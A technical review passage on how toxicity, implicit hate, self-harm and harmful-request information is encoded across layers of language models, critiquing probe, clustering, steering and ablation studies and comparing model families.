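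New probes on Qwen2.5-7B's final-layer activations scored 86.8%. Topic alone achieves 58% of their improvement over the 50% expected from guessing. The probes may rely less on topic than this suggests, since they might recognise the same texts by their insults. The clusters may also reflect more than topic, because openings full of obscenities could form their own cluster. But 20 clusters are coarse, and finer ones might predict toxicity better. A more direct test would balance toxic and harmless texts within each topic, so that topic couldn't be used to predict toxicity.

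The topic baseline also matters for claims about non-linear encoding. After the affine map MiMiC had matched the mean and covariance of toxic activations to those of non-toxic ones, Simai and colleagues' new probes, MLPs with five hidden layers, still identified toxicity 71.3% of the time. A linear probe should have very little left to use once the means are equal, so the MLPs could be using non-linear information about toxicity, but they could also be using topic. Topic alone predicts almost the same figure, 71.4%, and the map left much of the topic information in place. A topic probe trained before the intervention still picked the right cluster out of 20 for 42% of openings, down from 52%. The match between the two figures may be a coincidence, but it would be unwise to call the remaining signal toxicity without ruling topic out.

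### Harmless prompts with alarming words

The best tests of whether a probe responds to more than individual words use texts whose words are misleading. Most of this work concerns harmful requests. Its standard test set, XSTest, has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and 200 harmful ones with similar wording, such as "How can I kill a person?"

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used XSTest to examine safety-tuned versions of two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3-8B. They ran k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points without using labels, on each layer's activations. They then matched the two groups to "harmful" and "harmless" in whichever way gave the higher accuracy. Accuracy stayed below 76% at every layer. Giving every prompt the more common label would be right about 55% of the time, whether there are 200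 harmful prompts or 300, as the paper reports.

Lu and colleagues infer that activations do not reliably separate the two kinds of prompt, but clustering is a much weaker test than a trained probe, and a clustering score below 76% is compatible with perfect linear separability. K-means divides the data along the largest differences. Suppose prompts about computers and prompts about people lie 10 units apart on one axis, while harmful and harmless prompts lie 1 unit apart on another. K-means will sort the prompts by topic, and if half the prompts in each topic are harmful, its accuracy will be 50%. A linear probe could use the second axis to classify every prompt correctly. XSTest covers ten kinds of harmless prompt, from figures of speech to historical events, so its activations probably vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to harm.

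Trained linear probes detect more than the spelling of the words in a prompt. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained logistic regression probes on XSTest in four base models, three from the Qwen2.5 family and one Llama. Tsatsos tested each probe on kinds of prompt absent from its training data and kept harmless prompts in the same split as their harmful counterparts. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier given only the text.

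The probes' lead over the text classifier was less reliable on new data. Tsatsos also tested them on 2,474 prompts from two other collections, where the lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sound harmful but are benign. He concludes that they respond partly to whether a prompt sounds harmful.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports worse results for probes trained to detect malicious prompts. The probes did very well on prompts like their training data but much worse on others, and wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The pattern was similar at the first, middle and last layers. If a first-layer probe does about as well as a middle-layer one on familiar data, the task probably required little more than recognising words and phrases.

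The two studies' results may differ because their probes were trained on different data. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, where alarming words appear in both classes and so do little to distinguish them. Shah and colleagues' 55 probes had a much easier task, because topic or phrasing alone could separate their harmful requests from ordinary instructions.

A toxicity version of XSTest would include texts that contain slurs but aren't abusive, such as a harassment report that quotes one. The Gemma probe relies on word detectors, so it would probably flag many of these texts as toxic.

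### Toxicity without rude words

The reverse case is abuse that contains no abusive words, often called implicit hate. Researchers have built large datasets of it. According to *When to Invoke* (2026), ToxiGen contains about 274,000 machine-generated statements, toxic and benign, about 13 minority groups. Latent Hatred contains 22,056 tweets from American extremist groups' accounts, including 6,346 examples of implicit hate, each with a written explanation of what it implies. *SMARTER* (2025), which uses a slightly smaller version of Latent Hatred, lists six subtypes of implicit hate, including irony, stereotypes and threats.

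Ordinary toxicity classifiers have trouble with such text. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they did worse on ToxiGen than on explicit hate, and that even GPT-4o often misreads hateful metaphors. This affects probes too, because many are trained on a classifier's labels. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), for example, a model continues toxic comments, and a RoBERTa-based classifier labels each continuation toxic if it scores at least 0.5. Any veiled insult that the classifier misses enters the training data as a non-toxic example. The probe then learns to treat veiled insults as non-toxic, which raises its test score because the test labels contain the same mistakes. A non-linear probe that recognised them would score lower. High accuracy and a small linearity gap on such data therefore don't show how the model represents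 implicit hate.

The competing accounts of toxicity predict different results for linear and non-linear probes on ToxiGen and Latent Hatred, but published comparisons on either dataset are hard to find. A researcher could train one linear probe on explicit abuse and test it on implicit hate, then train a second linear probe and an MLP directly on implicit hate. The table shows the expected outcomes.

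| If toxicity in the model is … | Linear probe trained on explicit abuse | Linear probe trained on implicit hate | MLP trained on implicit hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| one direction | Works | Works, with a similar direction | Adds little |
| several directions | Works poorly | Works, with a different direction | Adds little within a subtype |
| partly non-linear | Works poorly | Misses some cases | Clearly better |
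| absent for implicit hate | Fails | Fails | Fails |

All the probes should use the same layer and human labels. The last row is a real possibility, at least for small models. If a model can't identify a metaphor as hateful, no probe can recover that from its activations, and the linearity gap would be zero only because the information is missing. It would help to prompt the model to identify which texts are hateful and to analyse separately those it identifies correctly.

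The subtypes need separate probes because, as with the ten-subtype example above, mixing several linear directions can produce a gap that looks like curvature. But separate probes would leave little data for each. *SMARTER* gives 4,153 tweets with a subtype label, or about 690 per subtype on average, while Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per token. A linear probe would need a strong penalty on large weights to avoid fitting noise, and an MLP would be even harder to train. ToxiGen is much larger, but its statements are machine-generated, so a probe might pick up differences in how the generator writes toxic and benign text. A direction learned on ToxiGen should therefore count as a direction for implicit hate only if it also works on the human-written tweets.

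## How the encoding changes with depth

Researchers who ask where in a network toxicity is found may mean the layer where a linear probe reads it best, the layer where a linear probe comes closest to a non-linear one, or the layer where changing it most affects the output. These layers can differ. For example, a linear probe might have an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 5, 0.88 at layer 15 and 0.80 at layer 25, while an MLP probe has 0.97, 0.88 and 0.86. Toxicity would then be most readable at layer 5 but most linear at layer 15, where the linearity gap is zero. If steering worked best at layer 25, three studies of this model could correctly report three different depths.

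### Linear probes at every layer

The most thorough measurements of readability come from an April 2026 journal article by Waldis and colleagues. They used more than 20 models, mostly from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families, and about 22,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Each model wrote 25 continuations of every opening, and Perspective scored all the text for general toxicity and five more specific attributes, such as profanity and threat.

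At every layer, they averaged the activations once over the opening's tokens and once over the continuation's, and trained linear probes on each average. The table shows the highest correlation between predicted and actual scores at any layer, averaged over the six attributes and six base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Activations from | Toxicity score of | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
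| Opening | Opening | 0.83 |
| Continuation | Opening | 0.73 |
| Continuation | Continuation | 0.72 |
| Opening | Most toxic of the 25 continuations | 0.67 |

A correlation of 0.83 means that the probe accounts for about 69% of the variation in scores, and one of 0.67 means about 45%.

The correlation peaks in the first third of the layers, declines gradually through the middle third and keeps falling in the last third. Results also vary more between probes at late layers. Waldis and colleagues trained 20 probes per setting, using different data splits and random starting points. Average correlations were similar at layers 1 and 23, but the standard deviation across probes was 0.006 at layer 1 and 0.038 at layer 23. A study that trains one probe at a late layer could easily get an unusually good or bad result.

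The curves were checked in two ways. In the first, the toxicity scores were shuffled, and the probes could no longer predict them. Any probe would pass this check, just as it would pass one that used random labels for comments that occur only once. The second check is more informative. It measures how much the activations help to compress the list of scores, and the compression is greater when a probe can learn the pattern from few examples. This measure also peaks in the early layers.

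The correlation of 0.72 for a continuation's own toxicity doesn't show that the model anticipates what it will write. The model takes each token it generates as its next input, so it has already processed any insult in the continuation by the time the probe averages the activations. Predicting the toxicity of the most toxic continuation from the opening alone comes closer to testing anticipation. But the most toxic continuation scored 0.61 on average after toxic openings and 0.25 after other openings, so a probe that detected only the opening's toxicity would also predict the continuation's to some extent.

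### Profanity, threats and identity attacks

Some attributes depend on single words more than others do. Waldis and colleagues measured this by scoring every word of an opening separately and computing

ζ = max t(w) − t(I)

where t(I) is Perspective's score for the whole opening and the maximum is over its words w. Suppose that "I know where your children sleep" scores 0.45 as a threat, but no single word in it scores above 0.05. Then ζ is −0.40, because the threat comes from the combination of words. Across the dataset, ζ was positive on average for profanity, sexually explicit language and general toxicity. It was around zero or negative for insults, identity attacks and threats.

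The probes predicted attributes that depend on context, such as threat, less accurately than general toxicity, and their accuracy on these attributes peaked at a later layer. Accuracy peaked at layer 7 for identity attacks and at a lower layer for sexually explicit language. Waldis and colleagues conclude that the lowest layers mostly capture surface features and that working out context takes more layers.

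The lower correlations are weaker evidence for this than the later peaks are, because threats are rare in the data. The average opening scores 0.04 for threat and 0.12 for profanity. If true profanity scores had a standard deviation of 0.20 and true threat scores one of 0.08, and Perspective added random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to both, even a probe that recovered the true scores perfectly would correlate with Perspective's scores at 0.97 for profanity and 0.85 for threat. This limit is the same at every layer, so it can lower the whole threat curve but can't move its peak to a different layer.

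The difference in depth is also small. These models have 32 layers, so layer 7 is less than a quarter of the way through. If identity attacks are most readable there, either the model needs only a few layers to process their context, or the probe relies on the names of groups, which are easy to detect early.

### Why other studies find toxicity in later layers

The early peak is for toxicity in the opening, which is text the model is given. Lee, Bai and colleagues studied how GPT-2-medium produces a toxic word, so their results don't necessarily conflict with the early peak, even though they took their toxicity direction from the last layer and found neurons that promote swear words in the middle and upper layers. A model can detect an insult in its prompt at layer 5 but not raise the probability of a swear word until layer 19. Waldis and colleagues suggest that lower layers build rich information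 about the text and upper layers lose some of it as they convert it into predictions of the next word.

The layer where probe scores peak also depends on which tokens the probe uses. The probes behind the early peak average over all of a text's tokens, while many other studies use only the last token's activation. In the sentence "Only an idiot would vote for this", the last token's activation at the network's input is just the embedding of "this", so a last-token probe cannot distinguish the sentence from "Most people I know would vote for this". The average already includes the embedding of "idiot". A last-token probe can detect the insult only after attention has moved information about it to the last token, so its scores start near chance and peak later, even in the same model with the same texts.

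The correlations for continuation activations roughly measure this delay. Those activations can reflect the opening's toxicity only if attention carries it forward or the continuation is also toxic, and the correlation took six layers to pass 0.60.

With last-token activations, though, the peak isn't necessarily at the end of the network. The Gemma-2-2B probe in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* used them, and its scores were easiest to predict from individual features at layer 10 of 26. Some features that help predict the toxicity score don't respond to abuse. One in the second layer appears to respond to well-formed analytic prose, and it lowers the predicted toxicity score and raises the predicted reasoning score. A toxicity probe can therefore pick up an early signal from a text's general style as well as from its insults.

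A different kind of detector also finds much of the signal early. Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2024), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, described each layer's response to a text with seven numbers derived from the geometry of its MLP. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, detected toxic text from the first three layers' 21 numbers with an AUROC of 0.947 in Llama-2-7B and 0.937 in Mistral-7B. A linear classifier that used the 224 numbers from all layers reached 0.992 and 0.985. The two detectors differ in classifier as well as in number of layers, so comparing them doesn't measure precisely what the later layers add. Still, the three-layer results are strong evidence that toxicity is detectable well before the output.

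### Choosing the most separable layer

One layer may be enough for a practical detector. *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction in Language Models*, by Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), proposes a way to choose it. At each layer, they find a direction using linear discriminant analysis, which corrects the difference between the class means for how much texts vary within each class. They project 100 held-out texts onto each layer's direction and keep the layer with the highest AUROC. They then train an ordinary linear probe on that layer, using 500 texts in total.

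The method was tested on four text generators of 1 to 3 billion parameters and four encoders, which turn text into vectors but don't write any. The probes often had F1 scores above 0.90 on datasets about harmful or non-compliant requests. The only test of toxic language was ToxiGen, the collection of mostly implicit hate, where logistic regression scored 0.735 to 0.749 in the generators and 0.699 to 0.725 in the encoders.

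Those scores are less impressive given that a classifier that calls every text toxic has an F1 of 0.667 when half the texts are toxic. The best safety classifier in the comparison, a small version of Llama Guard, scored 0.668. Ermellino and colleagues conclude that a single linear direction doesn't fully capture implicit toxicity, and they suggest trying non-linear methods. They did not train a non-linear probe, so it's also possible that the models barely represent implicit hate or that 500 texts are too few to learn it from.

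The chosen layer's AUROC was always within 0.015 of the highest found in a full search. With 50 toxic and 50 harmless texts, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.045, three times that margin. The errors partly cancel when layers are compared, because each layer is tested on the same texts, but it would still be hard to identify one best layer among several good ones with so small a sample. Since the chosen layer was nevertheless always close to the best, many layers are probably about equally good, which may explain the result more than the selection method does.

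Ermellino and colleagues also claim that the direction plays a causal role. They subtracted α times the probe's unit-length weight vector ŵ from activations that the probe had labelled unsafe, then gave the result to the same probe. Nearly all the labels flipped to safe, while random directions had almost no effect. But the new score is

w · (x − αŵ) + b = (w · x + b) − α‖w‖

which falls below zero for any activation x once α is large enough. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to w, so it barely changes the score. Both results follow from the algebra and would hold even if no later layer used the direction. Testing for a causal role would mean running the remaining layers and checking what the model writes.

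### Self-harm content in the last few layers

Other sensitive content can be most readable in much later layers. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports on linear probes trained at every layer of four models, using two datasets of text about self-harm. In both datasets, the information about self-harm was clearest in the last 3% to 7% of the layers, which would be around layers 30 and 31 in a 32-layer model.

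Self-harm is a topic rather than a kind of toxic language, since a message about it can be sad, clinical or supportive without being rude. Recognizing it may also depend more on context. "I won't be around much longer" could refer to suicide or to a new job, and you can't tell which from any single word. A late peak would make sense if models need most of their layers to resolve such cases.

The position of a peak also doesn't show how much higher it is than the rest of the curve. If accuracy rose from 90% at layer 10 to 91% at layer 30, the peak would be at layer 30, even though almost all the information was readable by layer 10. A claim about where a concept is found should therefore include the accuracy at every layer.

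The study also found that a self-harm direction from an early layer does not transfer to late layers. This is a stronger result than the low cosines between layers that Atil and colleagues found for toxicity, because two directions with a modest cosine may still classify texts similarly. The study's most accurate probes were not at the points where the two classes were geometrically most separable. This can happen because a trained probe can ignore noisy coordinates, whereas a simple contrast between the two classes includes them. The most separable layer may therefore depend on how separation is measured.

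### Whether encodings become more or less linear with depth

One common view is that a network gradually makes concepts easier to separate with a linear boundary. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, 2025) found that texts from different domains became more linearly separable in deeper layers. The opposite view is that encodings become less linear with depth. An insult has its own embedding at the input, so a linear probe can detect it there, but every later layer mixes it with other information through non-linear functions.

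A general limit on what layers can do helps to compare these views. Each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's and has no other access to the text. Taken over all the tokens, a layer can lose information about toxicity but never gain any. An ideal non-linear probe that used every token would therefore do best at the input and could only get worse with depth:

S_(l+1)(ideal) ≤ S_l(ideal)

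If a linear probe's score rises by 5 points from one layer to the next, the gap between its score and the ideal probe's must shrink by at least 5 points. Any rise in a linear probe's score therefore means that the encoding has become more linear. A fall is ambiguous, because the network may have discarded the information or made it harder to read linearly.

Real probes complicate this because they use one vector per text. Attention can move information into the last token or the average, which improves both kinds of probe. The table shows what each combination of results would mean for a well-trained pair of probes that use the same vector.

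| Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Likely change between two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Stays the same | Toxicity becomes more linear |
| Gets worse | Stays the same | Toxicity becomes less linear |
| Improves | Improves | Information arrives from other tokens |
| Gets worse | Gets worse | The vector loses information |

The curves from Waldis and colleagues come only from linear probes, so each trend has more than one possible explanation. The early rise could mean that toxicity becomes more linear or that attention adds context to the average. The long decline after the first third could mean that the encoding becomes progressively less linear, but it could equally mean that the network discards information that no longer helps predict the next word.

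Deciding between these explanations would require testing both kinds of toxicity probe at every layer of one model. A literature search found no study that did this. The closest evidence comes from Oldfield and colleagues, who compared linear and polynomial probes for harmful requests at two layers of Llama-3.2-3B. The gap between the probes was wider at the later layer, though only slightly on the larger validation set, and two layers are too few to establish a trend.

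Studies of other concepts mostly find that nonlinear probes are only slightly more accurate than linear ones. *Refit the Probe* (2026) examines tasks with strict formal rules, such as tracking nested brackets. At the layer where the relevant information becomes readable, an MLP was at most 0.75 percentage points more accurate than a linear probe, though the gap was larger at some earlier layers. This fits the view that encodings become linear with depth. But a layer chosen because the information is readable there will tend to have a small gap, and these tasks are far simpler than recognising contempt.

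Li and Subramani's study of words and their endings found no general move towards non-linearity with depth. The gap in selectivity was near zero or negative across much of the network for English, and mostly negative for word endings in Chinese, German, French and Russian. Turkish was an exception, where the gap was positive in several model families, especially for dictionary forms. A single Turkish word can carry many endings, which might make its dictionary form harder to read linearly, so the size of the gap may depend on the language as well as the layer.

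### A concept readable at layer 5 and at layer 20

Billa tested whether Gemma-2-2B's activations at different depths contain the answers to simple tasks, none of which involves toxicity. In the sequence task, for example, the model has to continue "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" or a run of months or letters. An MLP probe recovered 91% of the answers at layer 5, while the linear measure did not reach 60% until layer 20. The next table shows the first layer at which each measure passed a threshold.

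| Task | MLP probe above 50% | Linear measure above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences | Layer 1 | Layer 19 |
| Geography | Layer 7 | Layer 22 |
| Arithmetic | Layer 11 | Layer 21 |
| Opposites, plurals and past tenses | Layer 19 | Layer 18 |
| Analogies | Layer 20 | Layer 17 |

The linear measure is again the logit lens, which counts the answer "Thursday" only if the activation already points more towards that word than towards any of the other 256,000 or so tokens. A trained linear probe doesn't have this restriction, so these results don't establish that the first three concepts start out non-linear and become linear.

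Billa's logistic regression probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer for all five tasks. This suggests that the gap reflects poor alignment with the output words more than a lack of linearity, though the probes seem to have had the much easier job of separating prompts with one chosen answer from all the others. For sequences, the chosen answer was "November", which was correct for 10 of 433 prompts. A probe that always predicted "not November" would be right 97.7% of the time, so an accuracy above 93% is no evidence that the concept is linearly readable at layer 5.

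The tuned lens is a fairer linear measure. It adds a learned linear correction at each layer before applying the output matrix. For geography at layer 22, it raised accuracy from 26% to 70%. Overall, answers appeared two to five layers earlier, but a gap with the MLP probe remained, which Billa takes as evidence of non-linear encoding. That conclusion is too strong, because the correction was trained to predict all kinds of words in ordinary text. A linear probe trained to pick out the right day or month might still close the gap. Some of the MLP probe's lead may also come from memorisation, since the probe has about 2.4 million parameters and the sequence task has 433 prompts, drawn from a few familiar lists.

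### Where a change affects the output

The logit lens measures linearity poorly but predicts well how effective steering will be. Billa added difference-of-means vectors at every layer of Gemma and measured how much the probability of the chosen answer rose. For sequences, it rose by 0.350 at layer 24, the best layer by the logit lens, but by only 0.004 at the layer where the trained probe was most accurate. Across 24 pairs of opposing concepts, those that scored higher on the logit lens were also easier to steer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

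Near the end of the network, an added vector acts almost directly on the word scores, so steering works if the vector points towards the intended word. When the vector is added at an earlier layer, the remaining blocks transform it first, and its effect is harder to predict. In the arithmetic task, a small random vector added at layer 18 changed the output 2.5 times as much as one added at layer 24.

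If this carries over to toxicity, the best layer for steering should come well after the layer where probes detect toxicity best. Two results are consistent with this. The last-layer direction in GPT-2-medium points towards swear words, and subtracting it reduces toxicity. Rodríguez and colleagues added one difference-of-means vector at the middle layer of each of four models and saw no clear reduction in toxicity.

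In a counterexample, Goyal and colleagues reduced toxicity in Gemma-2-2B by steering with a single sparse-autoencoder feature at layer 10, where the logit lens scored zero on all five of Billa's main tasks. Billa predicts that such features can work where a difference of means fails. His tasks also each require one particular next word, whereas a model can avoid toxicity with many different words, so steering that is not aligned with any one word may be enough. This requirement also makes a score of zero hard to interpret. One of his 24 pairs, "dangerous" and "safe", scored zero at every layer and could hardly be steered, which shows that Gemma did not complete the prompts with those words but is little evidence of whether it represents danger.

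Waldis and colleagues tested the early layers of the base version of OLMo by skipping one layer at a time between layers 2 and 10 and scoring the continuations. The expected maximum toxicity rose by 2.0 points on average, and by 6.2 points when they skipped layer 7. The rise was as large as 16 points for profanity but minor for threats. They interpret this as causal evidence that information about the prompt's toxicity helps a model write less toxic text.

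The experiment shows that early layers affect how toxic the output is, but not that the effect comes from toxicity information in particular. Skipping a layer removes everything that layer would have added to the residual stream, including information about grammar and topic, but keeps everything earlier layers added, including any toxicity signal. A model damaged this way might swear more for many reasons. Without results for the upper layers, it is also unclear whether layers 2 to 10 matter more than the rest. A more specific test would remove only the toxicity direction at each layer, then let the model run as usual and generate its own continuation.

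## How model families differ, and how much architecture explains

Waldis and colleagues average their toxicity correlations over models from several families, which can hide large differences between families. Such differences could explain part of the disagreement over linearity, because researchers who reached opposite conclusions may have studied models that represent toxicity differently. Testing this requires applying the same method to several families. Few researchers have done this, and many of them studied harmful requests instead of toxic language.

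### The same method in several families

Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, looked for toxicity in five models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They ran 2,500 toxic and 2,500 neutral texts through each model and gave every attention and MLP block a score for how much its average activations differ:

S_l = Σ_i |toxic average_i − neutral average_i|

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the toxicity signal was strongest in the MLPs of layers 1 to 5. In Phi-2 and Gemma-2-2B, attention and MLP blocks both scored highly in early layers. In later layers, the MLPs scored higher in Phi-2, while the attention blocks scored higher in Gemma-2-2B.

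This score measures the size of a difference, which is a poor guide to how well a probe would do. Suppose the toxic and neutral averages differ by 1 at layer 5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class, and by 2 at layer 25, with a standard deviation of 4. Layer 25 has twice the score but an AUROC of only 0.64, compared with 0.92 at layer 5.

Beniwal and Singh also ranked layers by how strongly their activations affect the model's uncertainty about the next token, looking for layers where this effect is larger for toxic text than for neutral text. The five highest-ranked MLPs were in layers 0 to 5 of TinyLlama-1.1B but in layers 19 to 23 of Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers. Editing the MLP weights at the chosen layers nevertheless had similar effects in both models. The share of responses that PolyGuard, a safety classifier, flagged as unsafe fell by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama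 and 5.6 in Llama.

Steering can also have different side effects in different families. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. One test measures whether the model agrees with toxic statements from ToxiGen. Steering the models to refuse less made answers on this test much worse in Llama but hardly changed them in Qwen. Steering against bias closed less than 20% of the distance to a perfect score in every case.

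In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) trained logistic regression probes for harmful requests on five models from the Phi, Llama and Qwen families, using the activation at the last token of the prompt. AUROC exceeded 0.9 in every family, but the most informative layer varied with family and size, so they combined the scores from all layers. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that the most effective layer for steering also differed between models. Adding a harmfulness direction to harmless requests produced the most refusals at layer 9 in Llama 2 and around layer 13 in Qwen2.

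Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim about model families in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*. They examined two models each from the Llama, Qwen2 and Bloom families and concluded that refusal is non-linear in ways that depend on architecture.

| Study | Concept | Models | Method | Difference found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Toxicity | GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral | Last-layer linear probe and steering | Probe accuracy 91% to 96%; steering cuts toxicity by 31% to 47% |
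| Beniwal and Singh | Toxicity | Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, Phi-2, TinyLlama | Size of activation and gradient differences | Strongest layers and blocks vary |
| Duan and colleagues | Toxicity | GPT-2, Qwen3 | Directions compared across layers | Near-identical directions at layers 13–14 in GPT-2, 20–21 in Qwen3 |
| Siu and colleagues | Agreement with toxic statements, among others | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 | Five steering methods | Side effects severe in Llama, negligible in Qwen |
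| Goel and colleagues | Harmfulness | Phi-3.5, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen2.5 | Linear probes | All above 0.9 AUROC; best layer varies |
| *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* | Harmfulness | Llama 2 and 3, Qwen2 | Steering at each layer | Best layer earlier in Llama |
| Hildebrandt and colleagues | Harmfulness, described as refusal | Llama 3.2, Qwen2, Bloom | PCA, t-SNE and UMAP | Best layer and degree of clustering vary |

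Linear probes worked in every family that Yang and colleagues or Goel and colleagues tested. Most of the reported differences between families are in which layer works best or in the side effects of steering. Only Hildebrandt and colleagues infer from their comparison that the encoding itself is non-linear.

### Why clusters in a plot are not evidence of curvature

Hildebrandt and colleagues recorded each model's activations at the last token of harmful and harmless instructions. Their results are about harmfulness rather than refusal, because they did not compare requests the model declined with requests it answered. They then compressed the activations into a few dimensions using PCA, which is linear, and t-SNE and UMAP, which are non-linear and arrange the points so that close neighbours in the original space stay close.

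To measure how well the two classes separate after compression, they rescaled every coordinate to a standard deviation of 0.5 and computed the generalised discrimination value:

GDV = (average distance within classes − average distance between classes) / √D

The table gives the best value for each method and the layer where it occurred. A value of 0 means the classes overlap completely, and −1 means they form compact clusters far apart. D is the number of dimensions.

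| Model | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.45 (12 of 16) | −0.62 (9) | −0.69 (16) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 (24 of 28) | −0.60 (11) | −0.80 (15) |
| Qwen2-0.5B | −0.46 (1 of 24) | −0.73 (5) | −0.87 (5) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | −0.44 (4 of 28) | −0.71 (2) | −0.89 (18) |
| Bloom-560M | −0.41 (5 of 24) | −0.60 (23) | −0.65 (22) |
| Bloom-3B | −0.40 (6 of 30) | −0.63 (28) | −0.66 (25) |

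The non-linear methods beat PCA in all six models, which Hildebrandt and colleagues take as evidence that the encoding is non-linear. But the GDV measures how compact the clusters are, and a flat boundary can separate classes that are not compact. For example, if harmful texts sit at the two right-hand corners of a square and harmless texts at the two left-hand corners, with equal numbers at each corner, a vertical line separates the classes perfectly. After rescaling, the square has sides of length 1, so texts of the same class are 0.5 apart on average and texts of different classes are (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.21, apart. The GDV is then −0.71/√2 ≈ −0.5, about the same as the best PCA score in the table.

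PCA can also discard the direction that a linear probe would use. Like the k-means clustering that Lu and colleagues used, it ignores the labels and keeps the largest differences between texts, which may be in length or topic. If each text's nearest neighbours mostly belong to its own class, t-SNE and UMAP will still keep the classes apart. They would then separate the classes better than PCA, even if a flat boundary could separate the original data perfectly.

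Curved shapes in t-SNE and UMAP plots are weak evidence of a nonlinear representation, because both methods can bend and stretch the data to preserve neighbourhoods. Hildebrandt and colleagues also saw the harmful instructions split into several clusters at layer 11 of Qwen2-1.5B. The clusters might be different topics, such as fraud and weapons, each with its own linear direction.

They did not train a linear and a non-linear probe on the uncompressed activations, which they would have needed to do to test for non-linearity. Goel and colleagues' linear probes did well on harmful requests in Llama-3.2-3B, one of the six models in the table. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that one direction controls safety-related refusals almost as well as several do. It finds a more complex geometry for refusals in other contexts, but that geometry could still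 consist of several linear directions.

The family pattern also depends on how it is measured. Hildebrandt and colleagues conclude that Qwen models encode refusal early and Llama models refine it in deeper layers, which matches the PCA results. With UMAP, however, Qwen2-1.5B peaks later (layer 18 of 28) than Llama-3.2-3B (layer 15 of 28). Both Bloom models peak early with PCA but near the end with t-SNE and UMAP. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the best layer for steering is also earlier in Llama than in Qwen2, although that paper uses different models and a different measurement.

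### Many differences at once

Even a reliable difference between two families would not reveal its cause, because families differ in several ways at the same time. As a simplification that ignores interactions, the difference between two models is

Δ = Δ_architecture + Δ_data + Δ_tokeniser + Δ_size + Δ_fine-tuning

Comparing two model families measures the combined effect of all their differences, so we can't tell how much of it comes from architecture. Adding a third family gives another measurement but also introduces another dataset, tokeniser and training recipe. Raval and colleagues' finding that curved steering helps with rudeness in Phi but not in Llama has the same limitation.

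Comparing models of different sizes within one family can help separate the effect of size from that of family. Siu and colleagues calculated each steering method's intended effect relative to its side effects. By this measure, the best method for bias in Gemma and Qwen was LAT, which adds the main direction of variation between paired activations at several layers. In Llama, removing a difference-of-means direction worked best. LAT was also the best method for bias in smaller Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, so model size probably doesn't explain LAT's success in Qwen.

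Hildebrandt and colleagues use "architecture" to mean model family, which is confusing because Llama 3.2 and Qwen2 are different families with very similar architectures. Both normalise the input to each block, use gated MLPs and encode word positions by rotating vectors. Bloom has ungated MLPs and handles positions differently, but in the PCA results Qwen2 peaks at a depth closer to Bloom's than to Llama's. TinyLlama copies the design of Llama 2, which is close to that of Llama 3.2, but its toxicity signal was in early layers, while Llama-3.2-3B's was in late ones. If these depth patterns are real, block design explains them poorly.

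It is also hard to apply the same method to every model. Yang and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for each one, multiplying the toxicity probe's vector by 30 in GPT-2, 5 in Mistral, 3 in Gemma and 2 in Llama. Using the same multiplier throughout might have had almost no effect in GPT-2 or ruined Llama's output, and the comparison would have reflected the scale of the vectors and activations more than how each model represents toxicity.

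### How architecture might matter

Some architectural differences could plausibly affect how linear toxicity is, but the explanations below are hypotheses that nobody appears to have tested for toxicity.

Gated MLPs are a good candidate. In GPT-2, a neuron's activation is m = f(k · x), which is almost never far below zero, so the neuron can push strongly along its value vector but hardly at all against it. Llama, Gemma and Mistral use gated neurons, with

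m = f(g · x)(u · x)

where g and u are two learned vectors. Since u · x can be positive or negative, the same neuron can push towards toxic words for one input and away from them for another. This could explain why Yang and colleagues found far fewer value vectors near toxic tokens in these three models than in GPT-2. The newer models also have different vocabularies and training data, however, so gating is only one possible reason.

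A gated neuron also multiplies two weighted sums of the activations, which a linear probe cannot do. Gated MLPs might therefore turn a non-linear pattern into a linear one in fewer layers. Ordinary MLPs can also approximate products if they use more neurons, so the difference may be small.

The placement of normalisation could matter too. Llama and Qwen rescale the input to each block, while Gemma 2 also rescales the block's output. Suppose a block would write (1, 1) for a mild remark and (3, 3) for an insult. Rescaling both to the same length makes them identical, so a probe on this block's output could no longer distinguish them. In a real model, the output has thousands of other entries that can encode the difference, so normalisation need not destroy the signal, but it may change how it is stored.

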